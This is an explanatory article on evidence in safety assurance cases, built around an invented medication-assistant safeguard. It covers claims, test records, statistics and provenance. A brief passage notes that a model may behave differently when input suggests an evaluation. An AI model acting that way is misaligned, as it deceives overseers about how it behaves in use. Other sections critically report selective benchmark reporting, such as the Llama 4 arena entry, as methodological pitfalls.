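# Types of evidence in safety assurance cases and what each can support

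## Assurance cases and the four kinds of evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers usually call it a safety case when safety is the only concern. The broader name came later, when people began using the same method to argue about security, environmental harm and general dependability. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* gives a common definition, a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that the system is acceptably safe in the context where people will use it. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can make a system perfectly safe. The context is part of the definition because a drug pump that is safe on a hospital ward, with nurses nearby, may be dangerous in a patient's bedroom.

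Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, lists the usual contents of a case: the system and its setting, the management arrangements that keep it safe, evidence that someone has found and controlled the risks, the laws and standards that apply, and independent assurance that the evidence is sufficient. These cannot prove that a system is safe, because testers cannot try every path through even a moderately sized program and nobody can foresee every circumstance the system will meet. Rushby therefore treats the argument as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. There is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of that support, so much depends on the judgement of reviewers, who, like everyone else, tend to favour evidence for what they already believe.

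### Why some industries require one

Safety rules began as lessons from accidents. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong, and regulators then told companies which methods would prevent a repeat. This approach works well for building codes but poorly for a machine unlike any before it.

Britain changed its approach to safety regulation after 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to companies. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The new Health and Safety Executive (HSE) drafted rules that would require hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case, and after a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy the European Community issued a similar directive. Offshore oil stayed under an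 older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator or owner of every offshore installation prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. This requirement became law, as HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* explains.

Rushby writes that reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after figure is encouraging, but there is no comparison group, and other changes offshore in the same years could account for part of the fall.

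The requirement for an explicit argument came from the nuclear industry. British nuclear engineers had written safety cases since the 1950s, mostly as long narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s Britain considered an American reactor type that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers found they had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative. So they required an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. The early arguments were still hard to follow. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference the text before they could see the argument.

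Some safety-critical industries instead follow guidelines that specify the evidence but leave the claim and the argument unstated. Developers of the most critical software on commercial aircraft, for example, must meet 71 objectives in DO-178C. Such guidelines have a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements for it. That record is a strong reason to keep following the guidelines for similar systems, but a much weaker reason to trust them for new kinds of system. An explicit argument has the advantage for new kinds of system because a reviewer can examine the reasoning directly. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks for a safety case when a company seeks clearance for an infusion pump.

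Makers of health software in England already have a duty of this sort. The DCB0129 standard requires them to run a proportionate clinical risk management process, maintain clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organisations that deploy the software. Both standards are mandatory, and NHS England has opened a consultation on revising them. The manufacturer must also give its Clinical Safety Case Report to the organisation that deploys the product, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, a manufacturer must disclose the remaining risks but can keep the underlying files private.

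### Claim, argument and evidence

Take an invented example. A company runs an assistant that answers questions about medication. Some questions involve doses that could injure someone, and a safeguard should send those questions to a pharmacist. The company ran its own test with 2,000 prompts, and the safeguard missed 4. On the strength of this work the company would like to make four claims:

1. The safeguard passed the test.
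2. The safeguard recognises dangerous doses.
3. The safeguard is active for all users.
4. Users are not harmed.

In an assurance case, a claim is a statement that people can judge true or false. This usage comes from Adelard, the British firm that developed one of the two main notations for assurance cases. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples ranging from the safety of a whole system ("System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation") to the completion of a single task ("Unit testing is complete"). An argument is the reasoning that connects a claim to its support. Evidence, in Adelard's notation, is a reference to a supporting document, such as a reliability report.

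Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence. A much simplified case for the medication assistant might look like this:

An assurance case might claim that an assistant is safe enough for adults asking about their own medication. The argument would be that dangerous questions should reach a pharmacist, and that experience in use should confirm that this protects people.

    SUBCLAIM: The safeguard recognises dangerous doses.
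      ARGUMENT: It did so in a test that resembles real use.
      EVIDENCE: the test report; a comparison of the test prompts
                with real questions

    SUBCLAIM: The safeguard is active for all users.
      ARGUMENT: Every route into the live service passes through it.
      EVIDENCE: settings and logs from the live service

    SUBCLAIM: Users are not harmed.
      ARGUMENT: Injuries are no more common than in a fair baseline.
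      EVIDENCE: injury records; records from a comparison group
```

Real cases are larger and less tidy, partly because one document often supports several claims. Writers most easily leave out the lines marked "argument". Adelard treats the argument as optional where the link from evidence to claim is straightforward or the audience understands it well. This is sensible for a claim like "Unit testing is complete", but risky for the first subclaim above, "The safeguard recognises dangerous doses". If the company attaches the test report directly to that subclaim, readers won't see that the claim also depends on the test prompts resembling real questions.

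### The four kinds of evidence

The company's four claims call for different support, and the differences give the four kinds.

**Descriptive evidence** is a record of what someone observed or measured, such as a test result with its conditions. The company's test report is one example. It bears on the first claim equally well whether or not the prompts resemble the questions real people type.

**Interpretive evidence** consists of the reasons, studies and judgements that justify treating an observation as support for a wider claim. To use the test as support for the claim "recognises dangerous doses", the company needs reasons to think that the prompts cover the doses, drugs and phrasings that matter.

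**Implementation evidence** is evidence that a safeguard or process exists, is switched on and works as specified in the system people use. A safeguard can perform well in laboratory tests but be missing from the phone app. Auditors also distinguish between whether a control is well designed, whether it is present, and whether it has worked consistently over a period.

**Outcome evidence** is evidence of what happened to people or property when the system was used, compared with a baseline. For a system that gives advice on medicine doses, injury records alone can't show whether it increases or reduces harm, because people also take wrong doses after reading a leaflet or asking a relative.

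| Kind | Question | Typical item | Strongest claim it can support alone | Claim that people often take it to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What did someone observe, and under what conditions? | A test report with the prompts, the results and the version tested | This version gave these results on these prompts | The system behaves this way with real users |
| Interpretive | Why should the observation count towards a wider claim? | A study comparing test prompts with real questions | If the observation is accurate, it is a reasonable sign of the wider property, within stated limits | The system has the wider property |
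| Implementation | Is the safeguard present, switched on and working as specified in the live system? | Settings, logs and checks from the live service | The safeguard worked as specified in the parts of the service examined, over the period examined | The safeguard prevents harm |
| Outcome | What happened to people or property, compared with a baseline? | Injury rates among users and a comparable group | Over this period, these users suffered more, less or about as much harm as the comparison group | The safeguard caused the difference, and the next version will do as well |

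Interpretive evidence is unusual among the types in the table because alone it supports only a conditional claim. For example, a careful study showing that the test prompts match real questions would be useful even if the safeguard had done badly in the test, because it would strengthen the conclusion that the safeguard fails in practice.

A company with good outcome evidence still needs the other kinds, even though its ultimate interest is whether people come to harm. Outcome evidence arrives only after people have used the system, so it cannot support the first decision to release it. It also comes from a particular version of the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change outside the application owner's control. Last year's injury record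 may then describe a version that is no longer in use. To argue that the record still applies, the company has to show what changed, and for that it needs the other kinds of evidence.

### How the division relates to earlier schemes

The four kinds are a working classification, not the official scheme of any single standard, and other authors have divided the same material differently.

An early scheme for software came from the University of York, in Weaver, McDermid and Kelly's *Software Safety Arguments*. They objected to standards that judged software mainly by how it was developed, and proposed sorting evidence by its role in the argument. Direct evidence, such as an analysis of a program's longest possible response time, shows that the software meets a safety goal. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound because competent people did the analysis and it concerns the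 version delivered. Reinforcement evidence, such as the safety history of systems already in service, justifies extending the direct evidence to a more demanding goal. They expected direct and backing evidence for every lowest-level goal, and reinforcement evidence only where the first two were too weak.

This is the older scheme most similar to the four kinds, but the boundaries differ. Backing evidence about testers' competence is interpretive, while backing evidence that links a result to the delivered version is closer to implementation evidence. Service history can be outcome evidence only if it covers harm and comes with a baseline.

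Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, sorted evidence by technique instead: testing, analysis, review and field experience. They described how each technique can support a given type of claim and where it falls short. For example, test cases may not trigger every possible output. Field experience may come from a setting unlike the one in which the new system will run, and may not have exposed all the relevant errors. For any item of evidence, they then asked whether its type can support the claim, whether the particular item can, and whether reviewers can trust the item to be what it appears to be. The four kinds help answer the first of these questions.

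The most thorough inventory came from a systematic review of 171 publications, Nair and de la Vara's *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, which arranged evidence into a tree with 49 basic types. One main branch holds information about the process, such as plans, activity records and staff competence, and the other holds information about the product, such as hazard analyses, specifications, code and test results. An enlarged version, *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2014), drew on 218 publications and counted how many mentioned each type. Specifications of the causes of hazards and results of risk analysis each appeared in 51% of them, historical service data for the whole system in 12%, and operational testing results in 5%. These percentages measure what researchers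 wrote about, which may differ from what engineers submit to regulators, but they show that the literature covered analysis of what could go wrong much more often than what happened in service.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and proposed seven categories of evidence for AI assurance cases: empirical, comparative, model-based, expert-derived, formal methods, operational and field data, and mechanistic (evidence about how a model's internal workings explain its behaviour). They expected the categories to overlap and offered them as different ways of looking at a case, so an item of evidence can belong to more than one.

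A rough mapping runs as follows.

| Kind | York categories | Types in the systematic review | Categories for AI safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Direct | Results of tests, simulations and inspections | Empirical; comparative; a formal proof about a model of the system |
| Interpretive | Backing, on the soundness of the result; reinforcement, on extending it | Hazard and risk analyses; assumptions; staff competence | Model-based; expert-derived; mechanistic |
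| Implementation | Backing, on the match with the delivered version | Activity records; traceability between requirements and the finished system | Operational and field data on whether controls work |
| Outcome | Reinforcement, where service history covers harm | Historical service data, where it covers harm | Operational and field data on harm to people |

Some entries fit badly. A mathematical proof that a safeguard can never skip a question applies to a model of the safeguard, so someone still has to show that the running program matches the model. Plans also fit badly, and the table leaves them out. A plan for monitoring the service shows what the company intended, but a record of the monitoring is needed to show what its staff did.

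The most consequential mismatch is in the last column. Lee and colleagues put logs, audit trails and performance figures from real use into one category, operational and field data. The four kinds split that category in two, because a company can have excellent evidence that its safeguard runs every day and no evidence about whether anyone was hurt. The split makes the scheme less neat, but it is worth making because operational evidence is already scarce. Lee and colleagues found that no more than 10% of their studies linked safety claims to monitoring in operation and to the decisions that should follow from it. When evidence is this scarce, people may be tempted to treat a log of the safeguard's activity as a record of harm.

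### One item can play several roles

The four kinds of evidence are roles that an item can play in relation to a claim, so we cannot classify a document by kind without specifying the claim.

*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023), written for NASA by a group of engineers and philosophers, argues that evidence is always evidence of a particular conclusion, even when the speaker leaves the conclusion out. Its example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. To someone asking how the window broke, the rock is evidence that a rock broke it. To someone asking about a scratch on the floor, the same rock is evidence that a rock scratched the floor.

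Suppose the medication service keeps a server log that records each question's text and time, the software version, whether the safeguard ran and where the question went. One line is descriptive evidence when it supports the claim that the safeguard sent a certain question to a pharmacist on a certain Tuesday. A month of lines is implementation evidence when it supports the claim that the safeguard is switched on and working in the live service. If an analyst compares the logged questions with the 2,000 test prompts to find out whether the test was realistic, the log becomes part of the interpretive evidence for the company's second claim. The log alone cannot show that users are unharmed, because it ends when the question reaches the pharmacist. The company would have to find out elsewhere what dose the person took and what happened next.

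*Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) distinguishes source data from "evidence assertions", the minimal statements that someone draws from the data. The log is source data, and "The safeguard ran on every question logged in March" is an assertion drawn from it. The four kinds of evidence classify assertions in relation to a claim, rather than the source data itself.

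McCardel and colleagues turn their point into a procedure with four steps:

1. State the item of evidence as a sentence that could be true or false.
2. State the conclusion in the same way.
3. Imagine a well-informed opponent who accepts the first sentence and rejects the second, and write down the background beliefs on which the two sides would differ.
4. Put everything together as an argument whose conclusion carries a qualifier such as "likely".

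Suppose the log shows that the safeguard ran on every question recorded in March, and someone concludes from this that it is active for all users. That conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that every user's questions appear in the log. Even if the log is accurate, an older version of the phone app might reach the assistant by a route that isn't logged. Once someone writes the premise down, an engineer can check it.

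People disagree about how precise the qualifier should be. McCardel and colleagues advise doubting any precise figure for the strength of evidence, because real situations, unlike card games, seldom come with a known list of possibilities. Rushby is more hopeful about probabilistic methods. For the medication assistant, the cautious view looks safer at the start, since nobody yet knows how many users are missing from the log, and a number for the strength of the argument would hide that uncertainty.

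### Who produced the evidence is a separate matter

The kind of evidence does not depend on who produced it. A benchmark score for the assistant is descriptive evidence whether it comes from an outside laboratory or the company's own tests. If the company collects injury data on its own users and compares them with a baseline, the result is outcome evidence, even though the company has an interest in it.

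The source of an item of evidence can still make a large difference to how far people should trust it. Under the third of their questions, Hawkins and Kelly look for weaknesses in a set of test results, such as the software's developers having also carried out the tests. The medication company's results would have this weakness if the team that built the safeguard also wrote and scored the 2,000 prompts. Nair and de la Vara likewise found 26 papers acknowledging that items of evidence may differ in credibility with their source, or in how much they contribute to a given requirement. In aviation, DO-178B, the predecessor of the current software guidelines, set 66 objectives for the most critical software and added the condition that developers meet some of them "with independence" from the development team.

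If an outside laboratory repeated the company's test with the same prompts and also counted 4 misses, the company would have better grounds for its first claim but no new grounds for the other three. It is easy to overclaim without stating anything false by treating an outside result as support for broader claims, when it only makes the original result more credible. How much outside involvement adds depends on whether the assessor is the provider, a customer or a body independent of both.

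"Independence" has another meaning in this literature. Weaver and colleagues call items of evidence independent when they rest on different methods. Running a program and analysing its code without running it are independent in this sense because the two approaches rest on different theories. Weaver and colleagues recommend at least two items that differ in this way for any safety-critical goal. Two separately owned laboratories that both use the company's 2,000 prompts are independent as organisations, but their results are not independent in Weaver's sense. If the prompts leave out a dangerous drug, both laboratories will miss it.

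## Descriptive evidence: stating the claim and recording what a test showed

Test results count as evidence only in relation to a claim, so the medication company should write its claim before it looks at the results. Otherwise it could shape the claim to fit them. If all 4 misses involved liquid medicines, for example, the company could limit its claim to tablets and report no misses, and readers could not tell that it had added the limit after seeing the results.

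### The parts of a checkable claim

Nobody can check the claim "the assistant is safe", because it leaves open which version the company means, what users are safe from, and how safe it must be. A checkable claim has five parts.

| Part | What the company must decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which software, model and settings the claim covers | Safeguard 2.3, running with the January 2027 model |
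| Property | What the system should do | Send questions about dangerous doses to a pharmacist |
| Setting of use | Who uses the system, and how | Adults typing in English, in the web app, about their own medication |
| Threshold | How often it must succeed | At least 99% of such questions |
| Period of validity | When the claim starts and what ends it | Six months from 1 March 2027, or until anyone changes the model, the safeguard or the settings |

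The full claim is that, for six months from 1 March 2027 or until such a change, safeguard 2.3 with the January 2027 model will send at least 99% of dangerous-dose questions to a pharmacist when adults type them in English in the web app. This is much narrower than "the assistant is safe". For instance, it does not cover bad advice on questions that never needed a pharmacist, so the company would need a separate claim for that.

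The threshold needs a separate justification. If users ask 10,000 questions about dangerous doses a month, a 99% threshold allows 100 misses, and the company should be able to explain why that is tolerable.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets out a stricter form of the claims, arguments and evidence method that separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". The measured claim here is that on 12 February 2027 safeguard 2.3 sent 1,996 of the 2,000 test prompts to a pharmacist and missed 4. The claim in the table is the useful one, and it also needs interpretive evidence.

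Even the claim that "the safeguard passed the test" can be checked only if the company set the pass mark in advance. This kind of preregistration is best practice according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance advises evaluators to decide on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start setting up the model for testing.

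### What the record should contain

Guidance on documenting AI tests is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a US draft in January 2026, and the Network built on that draft. The aim is to record enough detail that someone who wasn't involved could reconstruct the test.

The record starts with the company's 2,000 prompts, which come from 100 templates, such as "Is it all right to take [number] tablets of [drug] at once?", with 20 paraphrases of each. It should include who wrote the templates, what they worked from, and whether anyone had already used the prompts to adjust the safeguard. The Network calls reporting results on items used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside a handful of items for exploration, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30%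 unseen for the final result. If engineers had used all 2,000 prompts to find and fix faults, the 4 misses would be the faults they had not managed to fix, and new questions would probably produce more.

The answers then have to be scored, and someone has to decide whether it counts as a miss when the assistant first approves a dangerous dose and then suggests calling a pharmacist. If another language model does the scoring, people should check a representative sample of its verdicts, and the company should keep the scoring model's logs along with the assistant's. Scoring rules can change results substantially. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that a changed rule raised one model's score on a composite index from 36 to 43.

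Settings include the model version, the prompt template, the exact version of the test code and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also include the model's host. According to the Network, different hosts may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how the host batches requests.

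Because answers vary, the test result depends on the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. Suppose the safeguard catches a certain prompt on 90% of attempts, and the company tries the prompt five times. If the safeguard only has to catch the prompt at least once, it will pass more than 99.99% of the time. If it has to catch the prompt all five times, it will pass about 59% of the time. The second rule suits a safety claim better, because one bad answer can cause harm even if the safeguard catches the other four attempts.

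Exclusions can change what a result means even when every number is correct. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) audited records from the AI agent Praxa. In one test, 27 of 139 cases failed, yet the report also listed zero "gating failures", meaning failures that would block development, because the developers had exempted all 27 as known gaps. The exemptions followed their documented policy, but quoting only the zero would have made an 81% pass rate look like a perfect score.

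Failed runs need similar care. In the same audit, the slowest 1% of the agent's tool calls were recorded as taking at least about 25 days. When only calls that the server completed were counted, the true threshold for the slowest 1% was 38 seconds. The difference came from 121 abandoned calls, for which the database had stored the largest number the field could hold.

Dropping such runs without comment is no better. Suppose the medication company had started with 2,040 prompts and discarded 40 because the system timed out. The miss rate could be anywhere from 4 in 2,040 (0.2%), if the safeguard would have caught all 40, to 44 in 2,040 (2.2%), if it would have missed them all. The record should allow a reader to calculate both figures. It should also give the date of each run, since the host may change the model's configuration the following week.

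### Keeping results and provenance together

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term evidence assembly for making observations, combining them into a result, linking the result to a claim and attaching the evidence's provenance. Provenance is the record of who produced the evidence, when, how, and on which version of the system. For a software test, they would include the test suite, the method for deciding whether an answer is correct, the platform, and the versions of both the software and its requirements. They complain that engineers seldom treat evidence assembly as one activity and instead split its tasks between the argument and the supporting files.

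That scattering causes trouble when someone repeats part of a test. Suppose an engineer patches the safeguard to catch the 4 missed prompts, reruns only those 4 and pastes the new results into the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet now shows 2,000 successes out of 2,000, but no version of the safeguard has achieved that. Version 2.3 missed 4 prompts, and version 2.4 has been tested on only 4. If every row includes the version and date, a reviewer can spot this quickly.

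Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reviewing results and provenance as a single package, then sealing it with a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the files' contents. If anyone later alters a row, the code will no longer match the files.

A matching checksum shows only that the package hasn't changed since it was sealed. In the conceptual working paper *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) describes the limits of several such tools. A digital signature ties a record to a particular key but doesn't make the record true, and a log can't show that it captured every event. To measure a log's completeness, Brömme proposes dividing the number of expected events that were recorded by the total number expected. The total must come from an independent source, such as a test plan, because missing events would otherwise be left out of both numbers. If the company planned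 six test runs and sealed the records of five, only the plan would show that one was missing.

### What published evaluations leave out

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, investigated how much of this context evaluators publish. They annotated 25 papers to find out what researchers recommend reporting, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, examined 21 governance frameworks and interviewed 10 experts. From this they designed the audit card, a form that covers six kinds of context:

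- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and why, and what would make the result out of date
- how they ran the evaluation and how to interpret the scores
- what access to the system, time, money and computing power they had
- how the evaluation kept its integrity, including who chose the evaluators and who paid them
- what independent review took place, and how readers can ask for corrections

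The form also asks evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored each published report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on every component. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on integrity. Only 3 of the 20 reports covered matters such as the selection of evaluators or conflicts of interest, and none gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. The missing expiry criteria matter most for the medication company, whose claim should lapse when its supplier changes the model.

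The sample was small and ended in February 2025, but *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger survey of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one of the minimum settings needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. Some evaluators may have kept better records than they published, but outside readers cannot use the unpublished ones.

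### How much 4 misses in 2,000 can show

Four misses in 2,000 prompts is a rate of 0.2%. Another 2,000 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count, so the company should report a range. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Its lower end is the true miss rate at which 4 or more misses would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer would. The common bell-curve approximation works badly for rare events, and here it gives an upper end of about 0.4%, which is too low.

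The 0.5% figure is below the 1% miss rate that the company's claim allows, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the 2,000 prompts are independent. A safeguard that misses "Can I take 12 of these at once?" is likely to miss "Is it OK to have twelve together?" as well. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 20 paraphrases per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Dividing 2,000 by 10.5 gives an effective sample size of about 190.

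| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample | Approximate upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 690 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the test no longer rules out a miss rate above 1%, even though no more misses have been found. To rule it out, the company needs more templates, because adding paraphrases would hardly help. With 100 templates and this correlation, the effective sample can never exceed 200, however many paraphrases each has.

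The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and 4 misses are too few to test it. Even if all 4 fell within one template, a standard estimate of the correlation would be only about 0.16. The company could get a better estimate from an earlier version of the safeguard that failed more often. Until then, it would be prudent to report the result under several values of the correlation, as in the table.

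NIST's report AI 800-3 presents a more flexible approach. It uses statistical models of each test item's difficulty to estimate accuracy on both the benchmark and a wider population of similar items.

If a test finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of approximately 3/n at 95% confidence. For 2,000 independent prompts without a miss, the bound is about 0.15%. For an effective sample of 190, it is about 1.6%, still too high to support the company's claim. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent prompts without a miss.

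If the company fixes the 4 misses, it needs to test the safeguard on new prompts. The bound does not apply to a rerun of the same prompts, because the company has adjusted the safeguard to them.

### How accurate figures can mislead

Selective reporting often means choosing where to start and stop counting. In the Praxa audit, a method for shortening an agent's conversation history cut the input to the next call by 94%, but the saving was 47% once Creadore and Woakz included the call that triggered the shortening.

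Running a test many times and publishing the best result has a similar effect. Suppose the safeguard's true miss rate is 0.5%, so 2,000 independent prompts should produce about 10 misses. A single test has roughly a 3% chance of producing 4 or fewer. If the company runs 20 tests, each with new prompts, the chance that at least one produces 4 or fewer misses is about 44%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models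 ranked between them. The margins of error on the two scores overlapped, so chance alone could have produced the gap. A company that published only the higher score would move up the ranking without improving its model.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators rejected the criticism and said they published only the score of the model a company released. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Testing many versions is a normal part of development. A company can avoid the bias by choosing a version on one set of prompts and reporting that version's score on another.

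### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

Sometimes the tested model is not the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released. The software developer Simon Willison missed that phrase when he reported the second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he later added a correction.

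LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder.

Accounts of Meta's intentions differ. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that Meta had labelled the entry experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* (2025) reported that a Meta vice-president called allegations of cheating "simply not true". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher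 like me what to do*.

Even on the interpretation most favorable to Meta, people could learn little from the score about the model they could download. Meta had publicly disclosed which version was tested, but in a place where a careful reader could miss it. If every mention of the 1417 score had included that version's full name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, readers would have been much more likely to notice that it differed from the downloadable model.

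### What a flawless record leaves open

Suppose the medication company avoids all these faults. It writes 2,000 unrelated prompts, freezes the safeguard, runs the test once, seals the full record and finds no misses. It can then reasonably claim that this version misses fewer than about 0.15% of prompts like these. The record cannot show that such prompts measure the ability to recognise dangerous doses in real questions, which is a matter of construct validity. It also cannot show that the live service has no faults that let questions bypass the safeguard.

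A recorded test result also cannot rule out that the model behaved as it did because the input looked like a test. The Network warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, even if the model never mentions it. For example, two thousand correctly spelled questions about overdoses might suggest an evaluation, since worried people at home tend to misspell the names of their medicines.

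## Interpretive evidence: deciding what a test result means for safety

A good test record supports the medication company's measured claim that its safeguard missed 4 of 2,000 prompts. Under Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the company needs a separate step to justify the useful claim that the safeguard recognises dangerous doses when real people ask about them.

This second step needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a theory, an explanation of why the measured property reliably indicates the useful one. In conventional software, engineers can measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the conditions in a program's decisions, and an established theory explains why full coverage supports the claim that the program has no unreachable code. The medication company has no comparable theory to connect a score on 2,000 prompts with safe behaviour in a chat service. Bloomfield and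 Rushby think it may be infeasible to find such an explanation after the fact for machine learning systems, which lack the structure and design that could supply one. The company therefore has to build the connection from smaller assumptions that it can check.

The second step can go badly wrong, as an example from the Second World War shows. The US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. Abraham Wald pointed out that the figures came only from planes that had survived, so they showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home. The engines needed the armour because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back.

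The medication company could make the same mistake by taking its templates from questions that an earlier safeguard had sent to pharmacists. The test would then leave out the questions that the safeguard had missed.

### The assumptions between the test and the claim

At least seven assumptions separate "missed 4 of 2,000 prompts" from "recognises dangerous doses in use".

| Assumption | How it could be false | What would support it |
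|---|---|---|
| The doses in the prompts are dangerous | Some are harmless, so forwarding them is no success | Pharmacists label the prompts without seeing the safeguard's answers |
| The prompts cover what people ask about | All the templates concern tablets and liquids, but people also use patches | A comparison with a sample of real questions |
| Difficult questions are as common in the test as in use | Liquid medicines are rare in the test and common in real questions | Results weighted by the real mix of questions |
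| A single message contains the whole problem | A user mentions two tablets at lunch and three more an hour later | Tests that use whole conversations |
| The safeguard passes for the right reason | It reacts to large numbers, whatever the drug | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the dose or the drug |
| The system behaves the same way in tests and in use | The model recognises a test | A comparison of behaviour in both settings |
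| Questions stay similar for six months | A newly popular drug brings new kinds of question | Repeated comparisons with recent questions |

An error in the third assumption alone could overturn the company's conclusion. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 prompts concern liquid medicines, and the safeguard missed 3 of those and 1 of the other 1,940. Its miss rate is then 5% for liquids and about 0.05% for everything else. If liquids account for 30% of real questions about dangerous doses, the expected miss rate in use is about 1.5%. The company would then break its promise to miss no more than 1%, even though the safeguard missed only 0.2% of the test prompts.

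Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the seven assumptions, and the doubts are unrelated, multiplying the figures gives about 70% confidence in all seven. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a more cautious calculation, which adds the doubts instead. Seven doubts of 5% make 35%, so confidence is at least 65% however the doubts are related. Neither calculation covers whether the live service runs the safeguard at all, which needs implementation evidence.

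### How much a result should change a belief

It is more informative to ask whether a result would have been unlikely if the claim were false than to ask, as people tend to, whether the result fits the claim. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes this a requirement: evidence must discriminate between a claim and its alternatives, including the claim's negation.

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to measure this, known as confirmation measures. Let C be the useful claim, that the safeguard recognises dangerous doses in use. Let ¬C ("not C") be the claim that it doesn't, and let E be the test result. P(E | C) is the probability of getting that result if C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. Two of the measures Bloomfield and Rushby present are:

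```
Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

KO(C, E)   = [ P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C) ]
```

The first measure comes from I. J. Good, who worked on it with Alan Turing while breaking codes during the Second World War. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio. The logarithm is positive if the result favours C, negative if it favours ¬C, and zero if the result is equally likely either way. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed the second measure in 1952. It runs from −1 to 1 and is also zero for irrelevant evidence. Both measures increase with the likelihood ratio, so they rank evidence in the same order.

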